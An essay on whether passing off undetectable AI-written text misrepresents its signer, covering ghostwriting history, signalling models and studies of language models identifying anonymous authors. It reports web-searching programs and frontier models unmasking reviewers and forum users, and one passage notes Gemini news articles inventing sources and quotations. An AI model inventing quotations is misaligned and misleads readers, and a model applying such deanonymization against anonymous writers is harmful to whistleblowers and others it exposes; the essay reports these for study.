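# Undetectable AI-written text as a false presentation of oneself: what a person's writing reveals, and when readers need to know who wrote it

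## The claim that writing shows its author, and the view that only content counts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to requests in ordinary language. Many people now use these programs to write letters, job applications, essays and forum posts that they sign with their own names, and readers often have no way to tell. People disagree about whether the signer has deceived the reader, and about what, and one small case shows both sides.

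Anna and Ben each missed a close friend's wedding, after promising to come, because a former partner was on the guest list. Anna spends an evening writing a letter of apology in which she admits this, makes no other excuse and asks whether she may visit. Ben types two lines of facts into a language model, reads the result, signs it and posts it. By coincidence, his letter matches hers word for word. The two friends who receive the letters do not know each other.

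According to the character claim, writing is evidence of its author's character, motives and abilities, so a person who passes off machine text as their own misrepresents themselves. Anna's friend can infer several things that her letter doesn't state. Anna was willing to give up an evening, she could see how her absence looked to her friend, and she admitted an embarrassing motive when she could have pleaded a headache. These inferences depend on Anna having chosen the words. Ben's friend assumes that Ben chose his, and so will draw the same conclusions about him. If Ben is indifferent, his friend has formed a false self, meaning a picture of the signer's traits, motives or experience that a reader forms from a text and that doesn't fit the signer. If Ben is as sorry as Anna, his friend's picture is correct, but only by luck, because the letter would have looked the same had he not cared.

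The opposing view, the content view, is that readers do, or at least should, care only about what a text says and how well it says it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Its most direct argument uses the identical letters. Readers have access only to the words, so if the words are the same, their effects on the two friends must be the same. Anna spent an evening on her letter and Ben spent two minutes on his, but that difference never reaches their friends. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong that goes on to reject the argument, puts it as "text screens off thought". The phrase comes from statistics, where one fact screens off another if the second adds nothing once the first is known.

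The content view also has a moral side. An honest author does not make an argument sounder, and readers who consider the writer as well as the words tend to bring in their prejudices about spelling, schooling and foreign phrasing. A person's own prose can also misrepresent them. A man who is very sorry but writes stiffly will seem cold in a letter he wrote himself. If a model produces the letter he would have written with more skill, his friend may get a truer picture of him. Defenders of the character claim have to concede this case, but they can reply that the friend cannot distinguish this man from an indifferent one with the same software, and so has no grounds for believing the truer picture.

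The argument from identical texts shows only that they have the same effect at the moment of reading. They may still support different conclusions and have different consequences a year later. Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, a treatise on persuasion from the fourth century BC, gives fast breathing as a fallible sign of fever, since a man may breathe hard without having a fever. Suppose two patients breathe equally fast, one from fever and one from running upstairs. A doctor who attends only to the breathing will form the same opinion of both, but the difference still matters because the doctor has to decide on a treatment. Ben's friend, likewise, has to decide whether to confide in him again, and how that turns out will depend on Ben.

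How much it matters who wrote a text depends on what the reader wants from it. A reader who commented on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* imagined two forum posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a claim about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Anyone can check the number, and it is just as valuable if a machine found it. The other is a collection of first-person accounts of atrocities, taken from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a machine composed those accounts, the post is worthless, even if nobody can tell. The view that only content counts therefore fits the first post very well but doesn't fit the second at all. It also fits most expository reading, where the reader wants to learn from the text, as with a manual. It fits evaluative reading badly, because the reader is trying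 to judge the author, as an employer does with a cover letter.

### Impersonation, invention and the false version of oneself

Deception about who is writing is older than language models, and it takes different forms. Judith Donath, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, collected cases from Usenet, a large network of public discussion groups, for *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* (1999). In one case, somebody found a terminal that a new user had left logged in and posted an anti-Semitic letter from his account to a group on Jewish culture. This impersonation made a real, named person appear to have written something he found abhorrent, and archive searches would keep turning up the letter under his name.

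In a group for cat owners, a writer called "keffo" posed as a girl in the eighth grade and recommended spraying hydrogen peroxide to keep cats off the furniture. Some readers blamed the cruelty of the advice on her age. Keffo was in fact a male university student. He had invented the girl, so no real person had lost control of their name.

Donath found that a milder practice, which she called status enhancement, was quite common. A man known as Barry told a weightlifting group how muscular he was. When a rival posted a photograph of himself and the others asked Barry for one too, Barry became hostile. He was a real participant speaking for himself, but if his boasts were untrue, he was presenting a false version of himself.

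Undisclosed machine text can serve any of these purposes. Ben's letter belongs with Barry's boasts, but it is harder to fault because Ben used his own name and every fact in the letter is true. He has not stolen anyone's identity, and a check would confirm that he exists and is who he claims to be. If the letter misleads, it misleads only about what sort of man Ben is.

AI-written text can mislead readers about its author only as long as they do not notice the machine. Such text is undetectable in the weak sense if readers or software cannot tell that a machine wrote it. It is undetectable in the strong sense if readers or software familiar with a person's earlier writing cannot tell that the text is not that person's. The strong sense is more demanding because style identifies people. The introduction to the cypherpunks mailing list, which Donath quotes, warned newcomers about a notorious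 contributor who posted under changing names but could be recognised by his dense ranting and pet words such as "pseudospoofing". Stylometry identifies or compares authors by measuring the kinds of wording habits that those readers could notice as they read.

A text can pass as human writing (the weak sense) without passing as the writing of a particular person (the strong sense). A friend who has ten years of Ben's messages may see at once that Ben did not write a text, but be unable to say whether a program or Ben's sister did. An employer with a single letter from a stranger has nothing to compare it with, so passing in the weak sense is enough to deceive strangers. Friends, colleagues and the regular readers of a forum are protected until models can pass as a particular person.

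### Character in the speech, and speeches for hire

The idea that a text shows its author goes back at least to Aristotle, who says a speech persuades through the speaker's character, the feelings it stirs in the audience, and the proof or apparent proof it contains. Someone who thinks only content counts would keep only the proof. Aristotle ranks character near the top, because people believe good men more readily on any subject, and most of all where certainty is out of reach and opinions differ. He adds that the speaker must achieve this effect through what he says, not through his existing reputation, which makes the passage especially relevant to unknown authors.

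But he was writing a handbook. In his account, character persuades when someone speaks so as "to make us think him credible", and an able speaker can learn to do that. The passage therefore supports the character claim as a description of how audiences think, but it also implies that speakers can manufacture the evidence audiences rely on.

Speechwriters in ancient Athens wrote speeches for litigants to deliver as their own. Attica was large enough that jurors seldom knew the parties to a case, and, according to *Performance as Evidence*, a chapter on the Athenian courts, they often cared less about which side had the better case than about which man was the better Athenian, which they judged from how he spoke. The courts expected litigants to speak for themselves, and Bruss (2013) explains in *Persuasive Ethopoeia in Dionysius's Lysias* that a strong prejudice against professionals made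 any sign of art in a speech a reason to doubt the speaker. Litigants who could afford a speechwriter therefore hired one, and good speechwriters hid their involvement by making the speech sound like the litigant's own.

Lysias was the most admired of the Athenian speechwriters for the way he portrayed his clients' characters. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek critic of the first century BC, reports that Lysias used a client's past actions and family to show good character, and that when the facts offered no such evidence, he created the character through the way the client talked. The sentences looked loose and unplanned, but Dionysius thought they were more carefully made than any work of art.

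Bruss separates two skills here that later writers ran together. One is giving a client words that suit his age, education and occupation, so that a farmer sounds like a farmer. The other is making the client seem upright, reasonable and moderate, whoever he is. The distinction applies fairly well to machine text. A writer who succeeds at the first skill produces text that is nearly undetectable in the strong sense, because the words pass as the client's own. A writer who succeeds at the second presents a false self whenever the client is not upright, reasonable or moderate.

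Lysias's *On The Refusal Of A Pension to the Invalid*, one of the surviving speeches, shows both skills. In it, a poor disabled man defends his small state allowance against an accuser who points out that he has been seen on horseback. He replies that a man of means would ride a saddled mule, while he has to borrow other people's horses. He also walks with two sticks where others use one, and nobody takes that as a sign of strength. If his hearers do find him able-bodied, he says, nothing should stop him from entering the lottery for one of the city's nine chief magistracies, and they should give the pension to his accuser as the real cripple. He comes across as wry, quick and without self-pity, and it is hard not to take his side. We can no longer tell whether the wit was his own or Lysias's. Scholars have argued over how much clients contributed to these speeches, and the same question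 arises with a letter that a person drafts and a model polishes.

Lysias could also argue the content view when a client needed it. He wrote another speech for a young man named Mantitheus, whose manner and appearance counted against him at a hearing on his fitness for office. *Performance as Evidence* notes that Mantitheus asks the council not to rely on surface signs of character. He argues that many soft-spoken, decently dressed men have done the city great harm, and that the council should judge by deeds.

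People have used human ghostwriters for some 2,400 years, and the practice gives mixed evidence for the claim that writing shows its author's character. Audiences continued to read character in speeches despite it. Few people today feel cheated because a head of state has speechwriters, which seems to support the view that only content counts, but these listeners already know about the speechwriters and so don't take a well-turned phrase as proof of the speaker's gifts. In Athens, where the audience expected a man's own words, the ghostwriter had to hide. Passing off someone else's text therefore misrepresents the signer to the extent that readers believe the signer wrote it and conclude something from that.

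Another commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* thought that nearly the same objection applies to hiring a human ghostwriter, but that this had never been a problem because ghostwriters cost so much more than a model. Their high price probably does explain why ghostwriting did little damage to everyone else's letters. But the explanation is incomplete, because if the character claim is right, even one hired apology is a misrepresentation.

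### What writers give off, and what it costs them

The sociologist Erving Goffman supplied terms for what readers pick up without being told. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), he distinguishes the expression a person "gives", mainly in words meant to convey information, from the expression a person "gives off", which others treat as a sign of something about that person. Observers know that people try to present themselves well, so they check what is easy to control against what is hard to control. On the Shetland island where Goffman did fieldwork, one crofter's wife would listen to a guest praise her cooking while watching how quickly he raised his fork to his mouth.

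Goffman describes islanders who enjoyed watching through the window as a neighbour replaced his everyday expression with a sociable one just before reaching the door. Some neighbours realised they were being watched and began smiling a long way from the house. Goffman says this game of concealment and discovery could go on without end, but he expects the observer to stay ahead, because people are better at seeing through a calculated performance than at giving one.

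In a letter, the words "I am sorry" are given, while the order in which Anna takes things up and the awkward sentence she keeps because it is true are given off. Donath applied this distinction to online writing. A man can type "I am female" in a second, but he may find it quite hard to keep up a voice and reactions that convince as a woman's. A language model produces both what is given and what is given off at the same time. Ben's statements are true, so he has not practised deceit in Goffman's sense. He has done something closer to feigning, Goffman's word for creating false impressions through what one gives off. The observer's advantage depended on people's limited control over what they give off, and that limit does not apply to a program.

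The same book can also support the view that only content counts. In the 1956 edition of *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, Goffman observes that people generally show others only the finished product, hiding the fact that it took hardly any effort or, sometimes, that it took long hours of drudgery. It is ordinary to hide this, and most readers of a polished book neither know nor ask how much work went into it. Hiding it becomes a problem when readers mean to judge by the effort itself.

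An economic model shows why effort can be informative. A costly signal is an act that shows a hidden quality because it is harder or more expensive for people who lack that quality. The standard treatment is Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*. An employer cannot see how productive applicants are. Some are worth 1 to the firm and others 2. Education adds nothing to their output in this example, but a level *y* of it costs the more productive applicants *y*/2 and the others *y*. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants will not study to that level if 1 is more than 2 − *y\**, and more productive ones will if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any *y\** between 1 and 2, so education then sorts the two groups perfectly. If *y\** is 1.5, for instance, a more productive applicant nets 1.25 by studying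 and 1 by not studying, while a less productive one would net 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying.

Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs less for the more able, and he counts time and mental strain among the costs. Without that difference, the signal can't sort applicants. If some device let everybody reach the required level at a cost of *y*/2, all applicants would net 1.25 by reaching it, so all would do so and the employer would learn nothing. A language model is such a device for any quality that people used to show by writing well or at length. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this effect on a freelancing site, where employers valued tailored applications highly before such models arrived but not afterwards.

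The same arithmetic also gives a reason not to regret losing the signal. If half the applicants belong to each group and nobody can signal, competition gives everyone the average wage of 1.5. This is more than either group has left after the cost of signalling, at any permitted *y\**, so signalling makes both groups poorer. The result depends on the mix of applicants. With four less productive applicants to every productive one, the average wage is 1.2, and the productive do better with the signal at a *y\** of 1.5. Education is also pure waste in this example, while some signals have value of their own. Anna's evening was partly a way of showing regret and partly something she gave her friend.

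Donath borrows a related pair of terms from biology. An assessment signal requires the quality it advertises, as a stag needs strength to carry large antlers. A conventional signal is linked to the quality only by custom, like a T-shirt with "Powerlifter" on it. Conventional signals take little effort to produce and are often good enough, but if too many weak people buy the shirt, it no longer indicates strength. Donath notes that in some Usenet groups the posts were assessment signals: members of a poetry group posted their own verses, and programmers answered requests with elegant code. Producing such posts required the ability they displayed. People without that ability can now produce them with a language model, so a poem or a piece of code that used to be an assessment signal becomes a conventional one.

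Donath had already seen this happen with the sender's address at the top of a Usenet message, which was fairly reliable when software filled it in automatically but stopped being so once common programs let users type whatever they liked. She mentions that weak signals can be remedied by punishing cheats, as happens to people who invent medical qualifications. But somebody has to catch the cheats first, and nobody can do that from the text alone when the text is undetectable.

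### How much a letter is worth as evidence

Suppose that honest people write a certain kind of frank letter with probability 0.6 and dishonest people with probability 0.2. An honest person is then three times as likely as a dishonest one to write such a letter, so a reader who receives one should triple the odds that its writer is honest. A reader who began at even odds should end at 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance.

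If half of each group uses a language model that produces the frank letter with probability 0.6 for anyone, the overall probability stays at 0.6 among honest people. Among dishonest people it rises to 0.4, the average of 0.2 and 0.6. The ratio falls to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The table gives the same figures for 100 honest and 100 dishonest people, and adds the case in which readers can tell the model's letters from the others.

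| Situation | Letters from honest people | Letters from dishonest people | Ratio | Share of these letters from honest people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses a model | 60 | 20 | 3 | 75% |
| Half use a model, and readers cannot tell | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Half use a model, and readers can tell: people's own letters | 30 | 10 | 3 | 75% |
| Half use a model, and readers can tell: the model's letters | 30 | 30 | 1 | 50% |

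In the bottom rows, where readers can pick out the machine's letters or the senders admit to using the machine, a letter that someone wrote unaided is as good evidence of honesty as it was before. Readers learn nothing about a sender's honesty from the machine's letters. So the loss comes from hidden use, and entirely from dishonest users, because in this example the model does for honest people only what they would have done anyway.

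A reader who does not know about the model still triples the odds that the writer of a frank letter is honest. This reader expects 75 of the 100 frank letters now in circulation to come from honest people, but only 60 do. Of the other 40, 20 come from dishonest people who would not have produced such a letter before. The first harm is that some readers trust people they should not.

A reader who does know about it will use 1.5 and will be right on average. But this reader gives every frank letter a 60 percent chance of honesty, including those of the 30 honest people who wrote their own. These people get less credit although they have done nothing different, and they cannot regain it by writing a better letter if the model can write that one too. This is the second harm, that honest writers lose a means of showing what they are like. As readers become better informed, fewer of them are misled,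 but honest writers lose more credit.

Which harm is larger will depend on how fast readers learn. Employers in Spence's model hire repeatedly, see how each worker turns out, and revise their beliefs until experience no longer contradicts them. They would lower their ratio from 3 towards 1.5 within a few rounds. A friend who receives one serious apology in ten years has almost no chance to learn this way, and may keep believing the old ratio for life.

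The calculation also quantifies the point about ghostwriters. If only 5 percent of each group could afford outside help, the ratio would be 0.6/0.22, or about 2.7, and a reader who ignored the possibility of such help would make little error. If everyone used the model, the ratio would be 1, and the letter would be no evidence. If four-fifths of the dishonest group and half of the honest group used it, the ratio would be about 1.15.

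These numbers are for illustration, and one of them is unfair to the content view. With the model's rate at 0.6, honest people gain nothing from its help, which leaves out the man who is sorry but writes stiffly. If the rate is 0.9 instead, and half of each group still uses the model, honest people send 75 frank letters per hundred rather than 60, so 15 of them get across something true that they could not have expressed alone. Dishonest people send 55, and the ratio of honest to dishonest letters drops to about 1.4. The stiff writer can now send a frank letter, but a reader who knows the odds will give it less than half the weight that the same letter carried before.

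## Kelsey Piper's identification test, and what a text reveals about its author

The frank letters in the example above counted as evidence only because the example assumed that honest people write them more often than dishonest people do. Whether real writing tells readers anything about its author is a question of fact. The answer differs for the author's identity, lasting traits, motives for writing the text, and methods of persuasion, and the evidence is strongest for identity.

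In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, described an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, a language model Anthropic had just released. She pasted in passages from her unpublished drafts and asked the model to guess the author. Given 125 words from the opening of one draft, a column about watching other countries' political television, Opus 4.7 named Piper as the most likely author. OpenAI's ChatGPT guessed the political writer Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

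Piper has published a lot of political commentary, so she next tested texts less like her public work. Opus 4.7 also named her as the author of a school progress report on a pupil's essays about Pokémon, and of a review of the wartime comedy *To Be or Not to Be*, although she had never published a film review. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. It also identified her from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, in a style she now finds embarrassing. This took a more insistent prompt, and she admits that the essay's subject, competitive debating, may have helped, since she has written about it elsewhere. ChatGPT also identified her as the author of the review and the application essay.

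Piper had the memory feature off, kept no information about herself in the account and used incognito mode, which makes it less likely that the software identified her from her account. She got the same result through the interface that programmers use, and a friend got it on his own computer. One reader who tried to repeat the test kept getting Alexander and Yglesias, then noticed that most of the guesses came from a long list of favourite writers in the account's settings. After the reader deleted the list, the answer was Piper every time.

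Opus 4.7 failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names, but its wrong answers were often close. Given messages that one friend had written in a private chat channel, it named two other members of the channel, Piper and another close friend of the writer. Piper thinks that people pick up habits of style from their circle, so a text can place its author in a small group even when it can't identify them.

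Piper also distrusts the reasons the models gave for their answers. Opus 4.7 supported its verdict on the film review by claiming that effective altruists, who try to do good by careful calculation, famously love that film. She doubts that they do. ChatGPT justified its answer on the application essay by saying that its author would clearly grow up to explain complex policy. She concludes that the models respond to patterns they cannot describe and produce detective-like reasoning afterwards. If so, their explanations cannot show how much of their success was due to style.

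### Topic, fame and style

Some people suspected that the model relied less on style than Piper thought. One of her readers wondered whether the training data included her earlier tests of this kind, so that "Kelsey Piper" had become a good answer whenever anyone asked for an author. Järviniemi, in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, did find that the model favoured certain names, so it will do well when one of those writers tests it. When it named an author for one bland sentence about a topic coming up in conversation with the writer's mother, it most often chose Scott Alexander.

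But the same model also recognised much less famous people. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. He cleared his custom instructions, changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor", and found that Opus 4.7 reliably identified him from his writing. Michael Lynch, a programmer who posts as mtlynch, got his own name from a passage of an unpublished book. Another commenter got only wrong names, of people who write about technology in quite different styles, and concluded that the model was relying on topic and favouring very prolific authors.

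The length of text required also varied, and Piper's 125 words look exceptional. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who tested the openings of two unpublished novels. Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of one and 1,132 of the other. When Stevens ran the test for another LessWrong writer, a long extract was enough but much shorter ones were not. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported a success with part of Tom Chivers's 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have seen the book in training.

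Järviniemi's other trials give some idea of how topic and style combine. He is a Finn with a doctorate in number theory who posts on LessWrong. Given two short messages about the experiment itself, translated from Finnish, Opus 4.7 named him in 12 of 30 runs and Kaj Sotala, another Finnish writer on that forum, in 17. Nationality and subject had evidently narrowed the candidates to a handful of people. He also tested a 500-word piece on the philosophy of science, cutting text from the end until the model stopped recognising him. Removing one sentence reduced the correct answers from 6 in 12 to none. In that sentence he admits to worrying that others will dismiss something as not objective. It contains no fact about his life, so he takes its effect as a sign that style matters, though the thought may be characteristic of him rather than the phrasing.

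Sotala became more doubtful after asking Opus 4.7 for five guesses at the author of each of five posts. It put him first every time, but the other guesses were all people from LessWrong's circle, who often wrote nothing like him. He suggests that the model may identify the circle first and then use the subject to choose a person, or that it may recognise him at once and then fill the list with people he is connected with.

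Stylometry is an attempt to isolate the part of a text that doesn't depend on its topic. The blogger dynomight, in *Pseudpocalypse*, traces the idea to Lorenzo Valla, who showed in 1440 that a document supposedly from the Roman emperor Constantine used language from some 400 years after his death. In the first modern study, published in 1964, Mosteller and Wallace examined twelve of the *Federalist* papers, political essays whose authorship was disputed between Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. How often a writer uses "war" depends mostly on the topic, so they counted filler words like "upon", whose use depends mostly on the writer, in 48 papers by Hamilton and 50 by Madison. Madison used "by" more often than Hamilton did, and "to" less often. Using counts like these, they attributed all twelve disputed papers to Madison.

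They had only two candidates. For the general case, dynomight imagines that each writer has a fixed set of yes-or-no habits, such as putting spaces around dashes, and that any two people have an even chance of sharing each one. Among 490 million people in the English-speaking countries, about 467 (490 million divided by 2²⁰) will match a given writer on 20 habits by chance. On 29 habits, the expected number falls to about one. If the topic has reduced the field to a thousand columnists, ten habits are enough. So the people who say that topic helped identify the author are probably right, but style may still have narrowed the field the rest of the way. Real habits are messier, and they overlap. Using many guessed figures, dynomight estimates that about 1,070 words would identify a writer, close to what McArdle found.

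For a time, a newer model seemed worse at the task. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up to Stevens's post, Opus 4.8 often refused to guess and never named the post's author. For one commenter, it identified the author from 500 words of a forthcoming post but failed on another text after four rounds of persuasion. Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained it to decline or it had lost some ability.

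A much larger test from December 2026 leaves little doubt that a model can identify an author from a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Given one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55 percent, which is too many to achieve by favouring a few famous names.

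Desai and colleagues also measured how well a paper's topic identifies who wrote it. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 new papers on language and computing, and asked it to name two researchers who work on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12 percent of cases, and in 53 percent when given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, the figure was 76 percent. A full text contains more content than an abstract as well as more wording, so the gap between 53 and 76 percent doesn't measure style alone. Content can reveal a lot about who wrote a text. Among 1,559 published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80 percent of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17 percent of the others.

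Identification also depends on the writer's fame, or at least exposure. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by conference reviewers whose names it rated completely unfamiliar, and 76 percent of those by reviewers whose names it rated most familiar. On Reddit, it recognised 69 percent of comments by people with more than 500 posts in a year in the same community, and 2 percent of comments by people with none. Piper's failures with her friends fit this pattern.

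The explanations were more truthful than Piper's experience would suggest. Desai and colleagues used software to check 5,414 factual claims from several models' explanations against the web, and found support for 96 percent. But a true statement about an author may not be what led the model to its answer, so this result doesn't rule out Piper's main suspicion.

### What writing says about traits

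A text can identify its author without revealing the author's character, just as a fingerprint can identify a burglar without showing whether he is greedy or desperate. A reader who knows the author's name can look up what else the author has done, but the claim that writing reveals character goes further, because it means readers can learn about a stranger from the text itself.

Psychologists began to study this by counting words. They compared how often people used certain words, such as "I" or words for emotions, with their scores on a personality questionnaire. The usual questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Later researchers applied the method to social media posts and used software to learn which words went with which trait. In recent studies, a language model reads the text and estimates the scores directly.

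Researchers then calculate the correlation between the estimates and the questionnaire scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates follow the scores perfectly, and 0 that there is no linear relationship between them. The questionnaire is imperfect because people tend to describe themselves favourably. Friends' ratings have different faults, so an estimate that agreed with both would be more convincing than one that agreed with either alone. The figures that follow all come from self-reports.

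According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Peters and Matz had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's personality traits from their Facebook posts and obtained correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. Openness and extraversion were the easiest traits to estimate. Piastra and Catellani obtained correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40 from written text. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) had small, freely available models sort authors into high and low on each trait, and none of them beat the best systems that predate large language models. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), Zhu, Jin and Coifman used 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences and compared three models' estimates with a short questionnaire from the same session. They stress the models' limits and urge caution about clinical use.

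A correlation of 0.3 means that the estimates account for 9 percent of the variation in the scores (0.3 squared), and one of 0.4 means 16 percent. If a model judges a writer to be more conscientious than average, and both sets of scores follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the writer's questionnaire score is also above average is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. That is 60 percent for 0.3 and 63 percent for 0.4, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Even an extreme estimate leaves wide uncertainty about the writer. If a text scores two standard deviations above average, in the top 2 or 3 percent, and the correlation is 0.3, the best guess for the writer's questionnaire score is only 0.6 standard deviations above average. The range that would contain 95 percent of such writers runs from about the 10th percentile to the 99th.

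The same correlation may still be useful for large groups. If an employer keeps the higher-scoring 500 of 1,000 applicants, about 300 of them will be above average on the trait, compared with about 250 if it chose at random. But the text is very weak evidence of whether any one of those 500 applicants is above average.

These numbers also suggest that models do not identify authors through their personalities. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 is equivalent to 0.07 to 0.13 of one of dynomight's yes-or-no habits per trait (the formula is −½ log₂(1 − *r*²)). All five traits together would supply well under one of the 29 habits a reader needs. dynomight assumed far more, partly because a language model that had read 4,500 words of the essay guessed the blogger's traits "unnervingly well". But people tend to find descriptions of themselves accurate, and a single case has no comparison group.

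So readers who form a firm opinion of someone's general personality from that person's own writing will often be wrong. This favours the content view, because if such readings are poor evidence anyway, little of value is lost when a machine writes the text. But the results apply to broad traits, such as agreeableness, in ordinary prose, and a reader often wants to know something narrower. Anna's friend wanted to know whether Anna had faced up to missing the wedding, and a frank letter that Anna wrote herself bears directly on that. A text is also fairly direct evidence of its author's ability to write such a text, as Donath observed of the poems and code on Usenet.

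### Motives and ways of persuading

Suppose that a restaurant owner sends this paragraph to the town council:

> Closing Mill Street to cars has cut the traffic outside the school, and I am glad of it. But three shops have shut since the trial began, and my restaurant took a fifth less in February. Perhaps the cold weather explains some of that. Closing the street only at school hours would protect the children without ruining the rest of us.

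A careful reader can tell a good deal about how the owner argues. The owner cites shops that shut, but doesn't mention shops that opened or how many shut in an ordinary year, and gives takings only for February. The owner concedes that the trial achieved its main purpose and, with "perhaps", admits that the loss may have another cause. The strong word "ruining" follows these mild sentences. Two readers who disagreed about any of this could settle the matter by pointing to the text.

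The owner's motive is harder to discover. The paragraph could equally come from someone who has tried to be fair to both sides or from someone who wants the cars back no matter what and has learned that councillors trust people who concede something. Someone following Aristotle's advice on seeming credible would use the same wording. Omissions are more revealing, but only to readers who know what the writer left out. If two of the three shops shut because their owners retired, and the restaurant owner knew that, the council has good reason to suspect that the owner meant to mislead it, but it could not have learned about the retirements from the letter.

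Language models make such a letter harder to interpret because they have their own habits of argument. Desai and colleagues asked models to identify which company's software had written a text and explain why, then collected the traits they associated with each company. OpenAI's models hedge their claims and point out gaps in the evidence. Claude's opinion pieces grant an opposing point before answering it, and treat the other side charitably. Gemini's news articles tend to contain invented sources and quotations. If the restaurant owner typed one angry line and asked a model for a letter, the concession and the "perhaps" might come from the software. By reading attentively and crediting the owner with fairness, councillors would then form a false impression of the owner.

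There is much weaker evidence that readers can recognise a writer's motives from a text than that software can identify the author. In an identification test, the experimenter knows the right answer. For motives, only the writer could supply it, and the writer may have reason to misreport it or may not know it. An experimenter can instruct people to lie and see whether readers notice, but that tests whether readers can spot false statements, and Ben's apology contains none. The restaurant owner's letter may not contain any either.

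A dispute over an anonymous essay shows why people still look for motives. *The Possessed Machines*, published on its own website in January 2026, uses Dostoevsky's novel *Demons* to criticise the people who run the AI industry. It argues that many of those making the key decisions are morally damaged, and that some who speak calmly about human extinction do so from numbness rather than wisdom. *Problems with "The Possessed Machines"* objects that this dismisses the calm speakers without answering their arguments. It makes a similar complaint about a passage on using a powerful AI to stop all rival projects, which calls the conclusion monstrous without saying which premise is false.

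Here the critic applied the content view, using only the text. Commenters offered two replies. One was that an intolerable conclusion is itself a reason to think some premise is wrong, even if nobody has found it yet. The other was that readers cannot check every step of an argument about a complicated moral question, so an argument that seems sound may still have been distorted by someone with bad motives. The commenter who made the second reply did not fully accept it, but it is a serious argument for the character claim. It applies to arguments too long or too uncertain for the reader to verify, but not to a short proof. It gives readers a reason to want to know an author's motives, but no method for discovering them.

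### Rewriting to stay anonymous

*The Possessed Machines* judged other people's characters while hiding its author's. It presented its author as a former employee of an AI company who had left in early 2024. A notice at the foot of the page described the text as a "sentence-for-sentence rewrite" by Claude Opus 4.5 of a handwritten original, made to conceal the writing style.

Commenters on *The Possessed Machines summary*, a LessWrong post, doubted this account. An archived copy confirms that the notice was not there on 23 January. It appeared on the 24th, after some of them had remarked that the prose sounded like a machine's. The critic thought that rewriting one sentence at a time would not leave so many traces of AI style, and that a machine seemed to have thought up the chapter titles and the stories in an interlude as well as worded them. "Genuine" and "genuinely" occurred 31 times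 in about 17,000 words. Chapter numbers were missing, and the essay referred to "editors" whom nobody could identify.

People also doubted that the author was an insider. *Problems with "The Possessed Machines"* points out that the essay contains no information that a well-read outsider wouldn't have. One reader thought the author had overestimated the influence of effective altruism inside AI companies, and another said this did not match their experience at all.

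None of this proves that the author lied. A reader suggested that the missing chapters might have contained identifying details. The critic admitted not knowing whether Claude adds "genuinely" when it rewrites, and proposed testing this on other texts. But the rewriting had removed much of the evidence that could have shown whether the author lied. A reader who knew the industry might have recognised an insider's turns of phrase in the original, but could not look for them in Claude's prose. The notice also came late, so the first readers had to work out for themselves that a machine was involved, and then had reason to wonder what else the author had left out.

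People often have legitimate reasons to hide their style. Piper defends anonymity because societies easily make reasonable things unsayable, and notes that for most of American history gay people like her could hardly have described their lives under their own names. She expects companies will soon be able to paste a former employee's anonymous review into a model and learn who wrote it. Desai and colleagues mention whistleblowers, activists, survivors of abuse, and academic reviewers who may face retaliation from people whose papers they rejected. Someone in this position who passes their prose through a model is trying to hide their name, which is different from trying to make readers think better of their character.

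Rewriting gives only partial protection. Desai and colleagues had Gemini rephrase texts to disguise the author while keeping the meaning. Two models' success at naming the writers of one small set of private reviews fell from about 41 percent to 15 percent, but Opus 5.5's success on Reddit comments fell only from 17 percent to 10 percent. Opus 5.5 recognised 32 of 34 stories by authors it rated very familiar, and still recognised 27 or 28 after rewriting. Sotala reports that Opus 4.7 identified him from an unpublished story that was about 40 percent written by a language model. More targeted rewriting may do better. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a program explain which features pointed to the author, then used the explanation to guide the revision. This made authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning.

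The facts in a text can identify its author even if the style is perfectly disguised. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarised the careers, interests and other details that 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News had disclosed in their posts. They removed names and links, then gave the summaries to a program that could search the web. The program correctly identified 67 percent of the users, and nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each search cost between one and four dollars. These users had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, so they were easier to find than most people. But the method did not need their original wording, so rewriting the posts without changing their meaning would not have stopped it.

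dynomight expects careful rewriting to hide an author's identity fairly well, but finds the prospect sad, because many people write under false names to be more open and more themselves. When software flattens the style, a bully's threat still works, but an account of an illness or a private grief may lose most of what made it worth reading.

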